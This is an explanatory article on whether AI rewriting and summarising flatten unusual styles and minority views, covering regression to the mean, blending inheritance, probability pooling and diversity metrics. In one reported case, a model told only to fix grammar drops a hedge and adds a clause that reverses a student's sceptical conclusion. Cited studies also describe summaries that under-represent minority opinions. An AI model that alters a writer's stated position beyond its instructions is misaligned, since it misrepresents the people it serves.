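# Regression toward the mean in AI rewriting: when combining texts erases outlying views and unusual styles, and when it preserves them

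## What it means to say that AI rewriting regresses toward the mean

In statistics, regression toward the mean is the tendency of predictions or repeated measurements of extreme cases to lie closer to the average than the cases themselves do. The children of very tall parents, for example, are usually tall, but less so than their parents. Some researchers now use the phrase for AI systems that write. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (Xie and Xie, 2025) uses it to mean that the output varies less than its real-world counterpart. In rewriting, the worry is that a system that polishes a text, or combines several texts into one, pulls the result toward an average and loses unusual styles and minority views.

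A break-up story that van Nuenen (2026) gave to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *Voice Under Revision* illustrates what people mean by regression toward the mean. The writer had recently left school, and van Nuenen instructed the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning. The original begins "We'd been friends since year 9". One long sentence soon describes the phone call in which the couple agreed to part and the "reoccurring" argument they felt too immature to settle, and it ends "but I'm absolutely broken." GPT-5.4 splits that sentence into several tidy ones, corrects the spelling, and puts "I am absolutely broken" in its own sentence, beginning with "Even so". It also changes the last line from "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying" to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying."

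The revision keeps the facts of the story but loses the way it was told. In van Nuenen's reading, the original's breathless run of clauses conveyed how overwhelmed the writer was, and the revision turns it into composed reflection. Van Nuenen chose this example because the changes were large, so it illustrates a loss of voice but doesn't show how common such losses are.

### Three tasks for a language model

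GPT-5.4 is a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To write an answer, it selects one of these, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training on a very large amount of writing, followed by further training to follow instructions. When the model combines source texts, the sources and the instruction are part of the text that comes before the answer, and they influence each next word alongside everything the model learned in training. No step in this procedure averages the sources.

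How much the sources influence the output depends on the task. When someone supplies only an essay title, the model has to fill in nearly everything, and it can't tell apart two people who type the same title. A request to rewrite a finished text gives the model content and wording that it can keep or replace. When merging many texts into one, the model also has to divide limited space among sources that may contradict each other.

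Xie and Xie took 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had ChatGPT produce new versions from the subject alone, from the title, from a summary, or from the full abstract with a request to refine it. The less information ChatGPT received, the more its abstracts resembled one another. Their diversity approached that of the originals only when ChatGPT received the full abstract. Findings about essays written from a title are therefore weak evidence about editing. But Xie and Xie compared the abstracts by meaning, and a rewrite can keep a text's meaning while flattening its style, as with the break-up story, so their result does not show that rewriting preserves style.

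Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar gap between ways of using a model. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model however they liked. Participants who had the model generate much of their text wrote essays that took no side about 69% more often than those without access. People who used the model lightly, or chose not to use it, wrote essays much like those of the group without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of the gap may come from differences between the people in each group. For example, people with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write the essay.

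Film reviews are a convenient example of merging. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of reviews in which critics directly contradicted one another on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing, for about 40% of the films. A summarizer with one paragraph for such reviews has to report the disagreement, take a side, or write something vague that no critic wrote, a choice that an editor working on a single review doesn't face.

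### Galton's parents and children

Francis Galton (1886) described regression in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, which compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples in all. Galton multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. Children deviated from that average in the same direction as their mid-parents, but on average only two-thirds as far. If a couple's mid-parent height was three inches above the average, their children were typically about two inches above it. Short parents likewise had children who were, on average, less short than they were.

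Galton explained this by arguing that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more remote ancestors, whose average height is about the same as everyone else's. The parents' unusual height is therefore diluted in the child, like wine mixed with a fixed proportion of water. This comparison is slightly misleading because it suggests that people become more alike over time.

The effect also runs from children to parents. Galton noticed that the mid-parents of exceptionally tall people deviated from the average only one-third as far as those people did. Stephen Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls this a point "not about genetics but about statistics". Whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated, cases extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, whichever comes first. A force that squeezed each generation toward the middle could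 not produce that pattern in both directions.

So why did the population not become uniform? Galton put the question in almost those terms, asking how every generation could contain the same proportion of tall people when tall people seldom have equally tall parents. The answer was that two opposite actions balance. Pairing people into couples and then regressing toward the average both reduce the spread, but the children of any given couple differ among themselves, and that spreads the population out again. Galton wrote the balance as an equation:

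v² × p²/2 + f² = p²

Here p is 1.7 inches, the distance from the average within which half the population falls. For children of similar parents, the corresponding distance from their own group's average is f, which is 1.5 inches. The regression ratio, v, is two-thirds. The squares stand in for variance, which measures how widely values are spread around their average. The population starts with p² = 2.89. Averaging the two members of each couple halves this to about 1.45, and regression reduces it to 0.64. The differences among children of similar parents add 1.5² = 2.25, which brings the total back to 2.89. Without regression, the total would be about 3.7, and the spread would widen. Galton had described regression limiting the spread in the same way in 1877, in work on peas.

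For AI rewriting, the important term in the equation is f. A rewriter could move every unusual text closer to the average and still leave the whole collection as varied as before if it introduced enough new differences. Language models can introduce new differences by drawing each word at random in proportion to its probability, but only measurement can show whether these make up for the differences the models remove.

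### The triumph of mediocrity

The standard example of misreading regression toward the mean is Horace Secrist's book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*. Secrist grouped firms by their standing in the first year of the data, then tracked each group's average over later years. The averages moved closer together, so it looked as though the best firms were declining, the worst were improving, and business as a whole was becoming mediocre.

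The economist Harold Hotelling reviewed Secrist's book in 1933 and objected that the convergence came from how Secrist had sorted the firms. If Secrist had sorted the same firms by their position in the last year, the lines would have spread apart. Firms at the top in any one year include many that had a lucky year, and these will look more ordinary in the years on either side. Hotelling wrote that proving convergence would require showing a steady fall in variance "not among means of groups, but among individual enterprises." *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Milton Friedman, 1992) quotes his objection at length.

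In a further exchange, Hotelling (1934) called one reading of the book's thesis "interesting but false" and the other "true but trivial", and gave the mathematics. Suppose the variance of some quantity across firms stays constant from year to year, and firms' values in successive years have a correlation r, where 1 means that firms keep their relative positions exactly. If we group firms finely by this year's value and the relationship is linear, the variance among the group averages next year will be r² times what it was this year. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls by 36%, even though the variance among individual firms is unchanged.

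Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people measured twice, with no treatment in between. The 285 people with high first readings averaged more than two points lower the second time, while the distribution for all 1,000 hardly changed. Similarly, if a researcher has a model rewrite only the most eccentric essays and finds that they become less eccentric, some of that change would have appeared even if the model had altered the texts haphazardly, with no pull toward the ordinary. Hotelling's remedy is to compare the spread of all the sources with the spread of all the rewrites.

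Convergence can be real even when some of the evidence for it is bad. Friedman criticized a 1989 book on productivity and a 1991 review of it, both of which argued that rich countries' economies were converging and used charts with Secrist's flaw. But the book also plotted the variation among individual countries over time, which did fall, so the thesis appeared to be correct.

### Three separate claims

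People who say that AI rewriting regresses toward the mean may mean that the outputs vary less than the sources (lower variance), that the outputs all shift the same way (a common direction), or that some rare view or style is missing from them (disappearance). Galton's regression implies none of these. In the population he described in 1886, the variance held steady and there were as many very tall people as before. Children of tall parents were on average shorter than their parents, and children of short parents were taller, so the shifts were in opposite directions.

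The claims are also independent of one another. Suppose five stories contain 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 contractions such as "can't". A rewriter that adds four to each produces 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Every story moves in the same direction, but the variance doesn't change. Another rewriter halves each story's distance from the average and produces 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The variance falls to a quarter of what it was, but the stories don't move in a common direction, because the low counts rise and the high counts fall. The most informal story is also still the most informal.

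A position can disappear even when variance rises. For example, 100 comments on a proposed road might include 50 in favour, 47 against and three that argue for a railway instead. Scored +1, −1 and 0 respectively, these comments have a variance of 0.97. If the rewritten comments split 51 in favour to 49 against and none mentions the railway, the variance rises slightly, to 1.00. A chart of support and opposition would not show that the railway proposal had been lost.

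Real rewriting tends to mix these effects, in proportions that differ by model and by feature. Van Nuenen had three models rewrite 300 personal stories and tracked 13 features of style. When asked only to improve the stories, all three models moved each feature's average in the same direction, for instance toward longer words, more commas and fewer contractions. Variance fell less consistently. On a wider set of 58 features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variance of 78%, and GPT-5.4 of only 60%. Contractions changed partly as they would under the halving rewriter, becoming rarer in transcripts of speech and, according to van Nuenen, slightly more common in written recollections that were already formal.

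Van Nuenen also tested whether a rewrite could be matched to its original by finding the source text with the most similar style. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites and for under 2% of those by the other two models, where chance would give 0.3%. Shifting every text's style in the same direction can be enough to make this kind of matching fail, so these figures don't prove that individual styles have disappeared. In the toy example, the story that went from 0 contractions to 4 is now most similar to the original that had 4. Only one of the five shifted stories would be matched to its true source, which is no better than chance, even though the differences among the stories are unchanged.

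AI rewriting can move texts in a common direction without moving them toward the human average. Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, and plotted each essay by its embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts similar in meaning get similar numbers. The students' own revisions had moved the essays slightly, in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, in roughly one direction, and into a region where no human essay had been. "Toward the mean" is therefore the wrong description if the mean is that of the students' essays.

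### Minority viewpoints and niche styles

Disappearance is the hardest claim to check because one must first decide what counts as rare. A minority viewpoint is one that appears in few of the sources, however well argued it is. It is a minority viewpoint only relative to a pool, meaning all the texts or writers from which the inputs come. A view may also be missing from a summary because the model never received it. If nine of 300 commenters hold a view and the model receives ten comments picked at random, the view will be missing from nearly three-quarters of such sets.

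A researcher could look for minority opinions by asking people whether their view differs from most others', or by having a program flag the comments least like the rest. The two methods may pick out different people, because someone can feel outnumbered while holding a common opinion, and a program may flag a common opinion that is oddly worded. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising public opinion and found that they systematically under-represent minority viewpoints. The choice of method affects how to interpret such a result.

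A niche style is a combination of features of wording, tone and form that few writers share. Many people use contractions, many write run-on sentences, and many misspell "recurring", but fewer do all of this while telling a story the way the school-leaver did. A rewrite can leave each feature within the normal range and still break up the combination. Groups can have niche styles too. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that the traces researchers' native languages leave in their English abstracts become fainter after a model rewrites the text. The study treats this as an upper bound on what happens in practice, because it put every abstract through the same model, while real researchers use such tools selectively or not at all.

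The break-up story lost its style and kept its viewpoint, but the reverse also happens. A student in Abdulhai and colleagues' collection concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku, when told to correct only the grammar, kept much of the plain wording but dropped the "perhaps". It also added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turns a sceptic into a supporter who is willing to wait.

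## The arithmetic of blending, sampling and recombining

In a simple example, ten people comment on a plan, and their views are placed on a scale, with nine at 0 and one at 10. A system that has to give a single position for all ten could report the mean, which is 1, a position nobody holds. It could report the most common position, 0, which erases the dissenting view. Or it could sample, drawing one of the ten positions at random, with a one in ten chance of reporting 10.

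No method is best at everything. The table compares each method's output with the position of a randomly chosen commenter.

| Method | Output | Average squared error | Exact matches | Variance over many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| Commonest value | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Sample | 0 or 10 | 18 | 82% | 9 |

The mean has the smallest squared error. If the ten numbers were estimates of the length of a bridge, averaging them would often be sensible, because some of the errors would cancel out. *Cultural Inheritance in Generalized Darwinism* (2022) argues that blending what others do can be an optimal way to learn, if the learner considers how successful those others are. But comments on a plan aren't estimates of one correct comment, and averaging them removes disagreement that a reader may want to know about.

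Across a large collection of outputs, only sampling matches the sources' variance of 9. A single sample leaves out the dissenter 90% of the time, and ten independent samples all leave out the dissenter 35% of the time. Language models usually fall between sampling and always choosing the most likely word, depending on a setting called temperature.

### Predictions vary less than what they predict

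Statisticians face a similar choice when a data set has gaps. They can drop every incomplete record, as many statistical packages do by default, or fill each gap with a prediction. *Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, describes dropping records as potentially wasteful.

Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.6, and a researcher knows the weights of 1,000 people but the heights of only 500 of them, chosen at random. If the relationship is linear and the researcher predicts the other 500 heights from weight, the predictions will have only 0.6², or 36%, of the variance of real heights. Hotelling applied the same arithmetic to groups of firms. The variance of all 1,000 heights, half real and half predicted, will be about 68% of the true variance. No one in the predicted half will appear unusually tall for their weight.

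Adding a random error to each prediction solves this problem. If the errors have 64% of the variance of real heights, the completed data will be as spread out as the real data. But the average squared error of the predictions doubles, just as it did when sampling replaced the mean in the table. The random errors also don't recover anyone's real height, since someone who happens to get three extra inches is no more likely than anyone else to be tall for their weight.

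Predictions cluster more closely when they are based on less information, which fits Xie and Xie's results for ChatGPT's abstracts. Choosing words at random can make essays written from the same title differ. But these differences don't come from the people who asked for the essays, so a collection can look varied without representing what those people think.

### How much variety an average keeps

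Suppose a system merges texts n at a time from a large pool whose positions have variance s², and each output's position is the average of the positions in its input set. How much the outputs vary depends on how alike the texts within each set are, which is measured by the correlation r between two members of the same set. This correlation is 0 if the sets are random and 1 if all the members of each set hold the same position.

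The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances, plus a term for every ordered pair of members. There are n individual variances of s² each, and n(n − 1) pairs that contribute rs² each. The total is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Turning the sum into an average means dividing by n, which divides the variance by n²:

variance of the average = s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With four texts per set, 25% of the variance survives when r = 0 and 85% survives when r = 0.8. With 100 texts per set, the gap widens, and the shares are 1% and 80%. As the sets grow, the surviving share approaches r.

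A varied pool therefore keeps its differences when similar texts are merged, but loses most of them when unlike texts are merged. For example, suppose 40 comments, 36 at position 0 and four at 10, are merged in sets of four. If the four comments at 10 form one set, the outputs are nine 0s and one 10, and the variance is unchanged. If the sets are random, the variance of the outputs is on average about a quarter of the original. Position 10 then survives only if all four comments at 10 fall in the same set, which has a chance of about one in 9,000.

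Sorting doesn't help a lone dissenter, who has nobody similar to be merged with. In the group of ten, any set of four that includes the person at 10 averages 2.5. Sorting can fully protect a minority from averaging only when the minority has enough members to fill a set.

The kind of similarity the system uses to sort the texts also matters. Comments grouped by subject may have a high correlation in subject and almost none in tone. Merging the comments within each group would keep the subjects distinct but flatten the tone.

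### Blending inheritance

Biologists encountered the same problem in the nineteenth century, when many of them, including Charles Darwin, believed that children inherit a blend of their parents' traits. In 1867, Fleeming Jenkin published an anonymous review of Darwin's *The Origin of Species* under the same title. He considered a "sport", a rare individual born with an unusual trait, in this case one that doubles an animal's chance of surviving. When it mates with an ordinary animal, their offspring have half the advantage. Its great-grandchildren have an eighth, and after a few more generations the advantage is too small to notice.

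*Darwin and the White Shipwrecked Sailor* (2024) argues, contrary to the usual account of this episode, that later scholars read "blending inheritance" into the review. It also draws attention to the racial assumptions in Jenkin's main illustration, about a white sailor on an island of Black people. Still, Jenkin's argument about sports depends on their offspring being intermediate, even if the name for this came later.

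Ronald Fisher proved the general result in *The Nature of Inheritance* (1930). If two parents differ from the population average by x and y, a blended child differs from it by (x + y)/2. The variance among children is the average of the square of this amount, which is a quarter of the average of x² + 2xy + y². If couples form at random, xy averages zero, and the children have half their parents' variance. If the correlation between mates is r, the fraction of variance that remains is (1 + r)/2, which is the formula for merging texts with n = 2.

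After ten generations of blending with random mating, less than a thousandth of the original variance remains. Fisher pointed out that for a population to stay varied under these conditions, new differences would have to replace half of the variance every generation. Resemblance between mates slows the loss, but even if mates were as similar as parents and children usually are, with a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the variance would disappear each generation.

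*Model 8*, a tutorial on cultural evolution, simulates blending among 1,000 agents, who each adopt the average trait of five random agents from the previous generation. The variance starts at about 1 and quickly falls to near zero. By the hundredth generation, the agents have the same value to eight decimal places. In another version, the agents make random errors when they copy each trait, before they average. If each agent averages n sources and the errors have variance e, a population with variance V will have variance (V + e)/n in the next generation. The variance stops falling when it reaches e/(n − 1), where it stays the same from one generation to the next. With five sources and e = 0.5, this is 0.125, an eighth of the starting variance. With 50 sources it would be about 0.01, because the averaging also removes most of the errors.

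Real inheritance avoids this problem because genes come in discrete units. William Wimsatt (2002) explains the difference in *Using False Models to Elaborate Constraints on Processes* with beakers of red and clear water. The beakers are paired at random, and each pair's contents are mixed and divided equally between them. If half the beakers start out red, one round of mixing leaves a quarter red, half pink and a quarter clear. The next three rounds produce five, nine and then seventeen shades, and more and more of the beakers are close to the middle shade.

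Genes behave like the water in the first round but not in later ones. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and B, and half the population carries two copies of A while the other half carries two copies of B. Random mating produces a quarter AA, half AB and a quarter BB. If AB individuals are intermediate, the variance halves, as it did with the beakers. But an AB parent passes on either A or B, not a blend, so two AB parents can have an AA or BB child, whereas mixing two pink beakers only makes more pink water. If mating remains random, the proportions and the variance stay the same in later generations.

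Discrete units can still disappear by chance, as the dissenter did in many of the samples. Fisher calculated that chance alone halves the variance in about 1.4n generations, where n is the number of individuals. A population of a million would take 1.4 million generations, and a population of ten would take 14.

A merged text may blend some features of its sources and take others whole. A phrase that a system copies word for word is a discrete unit. Formality is closer to a quantity, so a system can settle on a level in between. Wimsatt points out that for many cultural traits we don't know what "blending" would mean. It is hard to say, for example, what the average of two metaphors would be.

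### Features that survive and styles that don't

Recombination builds an output from parts taken whole from different sources. This keeps individual features from being averaged away, but it can still break up the combinations that make a style recognizable. Suppose half the writers in a pool have style AAA (long sentences, contractions and slang) and the other half have style BBB (short sentences, no contractions and no slang). A system builds each new text by drawing each of the three features independently from the pool.

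Every feature survives and is as common as before. Eight combinations now appear instead of two, each in about an eighth of the texts. But the original writers used only AAA and BBB, so only about a quarter of the new texts keep an intact style. The others might combine long sentences and slang with no contractions. Whether this is a gain or a loss of variety depends on whether one cares about the number of combinations or the survival of the original ones.

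The loss is worse for a style that has many features or few users. With ten features instead of three, only one text in 512 would keep an intact style. With three features but only 10% of writers using BBB, each B feature still appears in 10% of the new texts. All three appear together in only one text in 1,000. A researcher who counted features one at a time would find no change, even though BBB had almost disappeared.

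Styles are more likely to stay intact when the system draws from fewer sources. If it takes all three features from two randomly chosen texts in the evenly split pool, half of the pairs will share a style, and every text built from them will keep it. A quarter of the texts built from mixed pairs will also have an intact style, for a total of 62.5%. If the system pairs only texts of the same style, every new text will keep that style.

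Taking larger parts from each source also preserves combinations. Fisher describes the genetic equivalent, linkage, in which a parent tends to hand on certain genes together. Copying a whole paragraph keeps its sentence length, contractions and slang together. For example, if the second and third features each have a 90% chance of coming from the same source as the one before, 81% of the texts built from a mixed pair keep an intact style, compared with 25% when the features are independent.

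### When varied sources produce varied offspring

Averaging and sampling are two extremes, and people who learn from others may do something in between. In *How subcultures emerge*, Tureček, Kozák and Slavík (2023) give the example of a seamstress new to a town who asks two established seamstresses how long skirts should be. One makes short skirts and the other long ones. The newcomer settles on a length in between, while another newcomer who asks the same two people chooses a length closer to the short skirts. If both established seamstresses made skirts of the same medium length, we would expect newcomers to differ much less.

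An older model of inheritance, based on Galton's work and that of the statistician Karl Pearson, does not allow for this. It gives offspring the average of their parents' values plus a random deviation whose typical size is always the same. As Tureček, Slavík and colleagues (2019), in *Non-particulate inheritance revisited*, put it, this makes the offspring of identical parents as variable as those of very different parents. They propose a model in which the deviation depends on the parents:

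offspring = average of the parents + random deviation with standard deviation νσ

Here σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the parents' values, and ν (nu) is a constant. For two parents, σ is half the distance between their values. If the two seamstresses make skirts of 40 and 80 centimetres, σ is 20. With ν = 1, about 68% of newcomers choose a length between 40 and 80. If both make 60-centimetre skirts, every newcomer does too.

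The constant ν determines whether a population keeps its variety. When parents pair at random and all have equal numbers of offspring, averaging leaves half of the original variance, and the random deviations add ν²/2 times the original variance. The expected variance in the next generation is therefore (1 + ν²)/2 times the original. Pure averaging means ν = 0, which gives Fisher's loss of one half. The variance holds steady at ν = 1 and grows when ν is above 1.

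Sampling one of the parents also keeps the variance steady, because the result is always exactly σ away from the parents' average. This holds however similar the parents are, because sampling restores as much variety as averaging removes, which is a little for similar parents and a lot for dissimilar ones. Merging like with like therefore matters most in a system that averages. In a system that samples, it can affect which combinations of features survive, but not the variance.

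The 2019 paper simulates a case much like Jenkin's. Everyone in the population has a trait value of 10 except one individual, who has 11, and the individuals closest to a target of 120 survive to reproduce. In some runs the differences died out and the population got stuck far from 120, while in others variety grew and the population reached the target. The same settings could produce either outcome. When ν was too large, the differences kept growing and the population never settled. These results depend on selection, so they apply to rewriting only if someone chooses which outputs to keep.

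The 2023 simulations had no such selection. Agents, each with ten traits, learned from one another over 200 steps and could prefer partners similar to themselves. When this preference was strong enough and the spread of results depended mainly on the distance between partners, the population split into clusters with little variation inside each one. When a large random deviation of constant size was added, the population stayed in one group. Merging similar items can thus preserve the differences between groups while removing those within them.

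Two experiments have tested the idea on people. In *The shape of the cultural transmission of shapes*, participants in Prague and two communities in Cameroon passed on physical artefacts over three generations. The model in which variation depends on the parents outperformed the alternatives in every task, although the effect's strength varied with the learners' background. In *Social transmission is conformist, variation is guided, variance is proportional*, players of a trivia game saw earlier players' answers before making numerical estimates, and their estimates varied more when the earlier answers did. Players also leaned toward answers that agreed with one another, which would put a lone dissenting answer at a disadvantage.

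A rival explanation is that variation grows with the size of the parents' values, not with the difference between them. Jirout (2026) studies this possibility, citing Weber's law. This is a finding in psychology that people's errors in judging a quantity grow with the quantity. Someone copying a two-metre spear will probably be off by more centimetres than someone copying a short arrow, even if each works from identical examples. Large objects also tend to differ from one another by more centimetres, so an experiment has to separate the two effects. A language model may not behave the way people do, whichever explanation is right for them.

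### Averaging probabilities and multiplying them

A source can also be a set of probabilities, such as the chances that a writer or a language model would use each of several phrases. Two standard ways to combine such sources are linear pooling and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling averages the probabilities for each phrase. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, takes the nth root, where n is the number of sources, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

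Suppose a niche phrase has a probability of 0.50 in one source and 0.02 in the other, and the only alternative is a plainer phrase, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. Linear pooling averages the niche phrase's two probabilities, giving (0.50 + 0.02)/2 = 0.26. Logarithmic pooling takes the square root of the product of each phrase's probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The square roots are √(0.50 × 0.02) = 0.1 for the niche phrase and √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.7 for the plainer one. After rescaling, the niche phrase has a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125, less than half of what linear pooling gives it.

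The gap is widest when a source gives a phrase zero probability. If the second source gave the niche phrase a probability of zero, linear pooling would still give it 0.25, but logarithmic pooling would give it zero. Under logarithmic pooling, a zero from any one source eliminates a phrase, however probable it is in the others. This is useful when the sources are used to check for errors, but it can erase a phrase that only one group of writers uses.

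The two methods also treat disagreement differently. Suppose one source assigns most of its probability to positions near 0 and the other to positions near 10, each with the same bell-shaped spread. Linear pooling averages the probabilities rather than the positions, so it produces two humps, one at 0 and one at 10, and a sample from it will resemble one of the sources. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, which produces a blend with a single hump at 5, where both sources assigned little probability.

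An engineer can apply either method to the predictions of two language models. A single model asked to merge two texts does not explicitly carry out either calculation, and one can tell which its behaviour resembles only by examining its outputs.

A niche phrase can remain possible after pooling and still not appear. In the example, a system that always chose the likelier phrase would pick the plainer one under both methods. Sampling would produce the niche phrase 26% of the time after linear pooling and 12.5% after logarithmic pooling.

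Even linear pooling with sampling can break up a style if the system pools the probabilities again at every word. Pooling once over whole texts is equivalent to choosing a source at random and taking the entire text from it, so AAA and BBB both stay intact. If the system pools at every word, it effectively chooses a source again each time, so a text can start in one style and continue in another. But the words already written also affect the probabilities of the next ones, so a text that begins with slang may continue with it whichever source supplies the next word.

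## How loss of variety is measured

Variance is easy to calculate for positions on a scale or counts of contractions, because these are already numbers. To compare the meanings of whole texts, researchers usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

### The main measures

We can picture an embedding as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

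cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose two texts have the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0.

Researchers usually summarize how similar a collection of texts is by averaging the similarity over all pairs. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) calculates this average both for answers from a single model and for answers from two different models. The first figure is relevant when everyone uses the same tool, and the second helps show whether using different tools would add variety.

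Another method is to average all the embeddings and measure how similar each text is to this centre. If every embedding has length 1 and the collection is large, the average similarity to the centre is about the square root of the average similarity between pairs. A pair average of 0.64 therefore corresponds to a centre average of 0.80, so the two figures are not directly comparable. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses the most central text, rather than the average, as the centre. It also measures the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, which helps to reveal near-duplicates.

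A test for movement toward the mean should measure distance from the centre of the source texts, because rewrites can become more alike while moving away from that centre. This seems to have happened when the models revised the self-driving car essays.

For style, researchers can calculate the variance of features such as sentence length or writing complexity. For wording, they can count distinct words or measure how much texts overlap. Self-BLEU, a common overlap measure, compares short runs of words. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) points out that Self-BLEU, too, is an average over pairs.

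Researchers can also label the idea in each text and count the labels. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) does this for factual claims, using a formula that takes account of how common each claim is:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is idea i's share of the collection. Four equally common ideas have an effective number of 4. If one idea makes up 97% of the collection and the other three make up 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

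### Three comments on a road

These measures can disagree even about three short texts:

- A: "The council should close the road to cars."
- B: "The council should not close the road to cars."
- C: "Traffic ought to be banned from that street."

A and B share seven of their eight distinct words but take opposite sides. A and C take the same side but share only one of their 14 distinct words, "to".

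If we define the difference between two texts as the proportion of their words that they don't share, the average difference among the three comments is 0.66. The average rises to 0.93 if a system drops B, the only comment with an opposing view. If it drops C instead, both views remain but the average falls to 0.125.

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements from before and after the release of ChatGPT, written by 372,793 applicants to American colleges. The diversity of words increased, but the diversity of ideas fell, both within essays and between them. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but three controlled experiments also found that using AI produced this pattern.

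### Similar meanings in different words

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with human judgment. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three rating each pair. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. The correlation between embedding similarity and ratings of similarity in form was only 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

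In one pair, both answers explained what a linear graph is. Their embedding similarity was 0.85, but their definitions were incompatible and one answer was much longer. The raters gave the pair 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended questions, using 25 measures. For each measure they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers to any of the questions. They combined the three into one score:

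N = (random − between models) / (random − within a model)

A score (N) of 1 means that answers from two models differ no more than two answers from one model do, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random answers. For embeddings, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. It is 0.34 for BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and 0.10 for whether an answer ends with a stock phrase, such as an offer of further help.

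Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". But some aspects of form were also similar across models, including the mix of parts of speech and the emotional tone.

They also followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. But when measured by embeddings alone, different models seemed to converge, as the distance between them fell by 10%. The models' sizes and designs also changed over the period, so the cause is unclear. The models were answering questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewriting, where a source text supplies much of the content.

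A high similarity score also has to be compared with a suitable baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that models' answers to open-ended requests are strikingly alike. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, which made scores above 0.8 look remarkable. But when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs behind the original claim scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence remained. For rewriting, the natural baseline is the similarity of the source texts to one another.

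### Teaching materials with the details masked

Two maths problems can contain different names and numbers and still ask students to do the same thing. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, therefore measured similarity before and after replacing such details with labels. They compared the output of six models with 1,477 maths problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments that teachers had written on student essays. In the essay comments, they masked quotations and suggested wording.

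Measured by embeddings, the models' essay comments were more similar to one another than the teachers' were, by 27–50% before masking and 48–59% after. The models' comments had looked more varied than they were partly because they quoted different essays.

For the maths problems, masking had the opposite effect. The gap shrank from 41–112% to 17–60%, because much of the variety in the human problems also came from names and numbers. Masking these details raised the human problems' average similarity from 0.35 to 0.48, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 0.65 to 0.69.

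Tan and colleagues also used a model to label what students had to do in each maths problem. Simple computation was the task in about 49% of the human-written problems and 81% of the model-written ones. Analysing someone's reasoning and connecting two representations, such as an equation and a graph, were each the task in less than 1% of the model-written problems.

### Why two studies of fiction disagree

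Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, had GPT-5 write first chapters of novels. Chapters written from a one-line request for a literary novel had an average similarity of 0.682. A more detailed prompt, with instructions about planning and quality and a biography of an imaginary author modelled on a real one, reduced the average to 0.580. The average for 258 human novels that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes was 0.635. In science fiction and mystery, too, the detailed prompts produced more variety than the human novels, and the basic prompts produced less.

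Wilkens didn't test the parts of the detailed prompt separately, but much of the variety probably came from the differences between the imaginary authors' biographies. Chapters written from the same biography had an average similarity of 0.71, higher than that of the chapters from the one-line request. Telling the model to write as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016 made no measurable difference.

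The comparison with human novels is less certain. Wilkens compared single AI chapters with whole novels, representing each novel by the average of its parts' embeddings. Averaging can smooth out what is distinctive about a passage, so whole novels may look more alike than their first chapters would. Wilkens did check that a novel's opening resembles the rest of it, but this doesn't show how much openings differ from one another.

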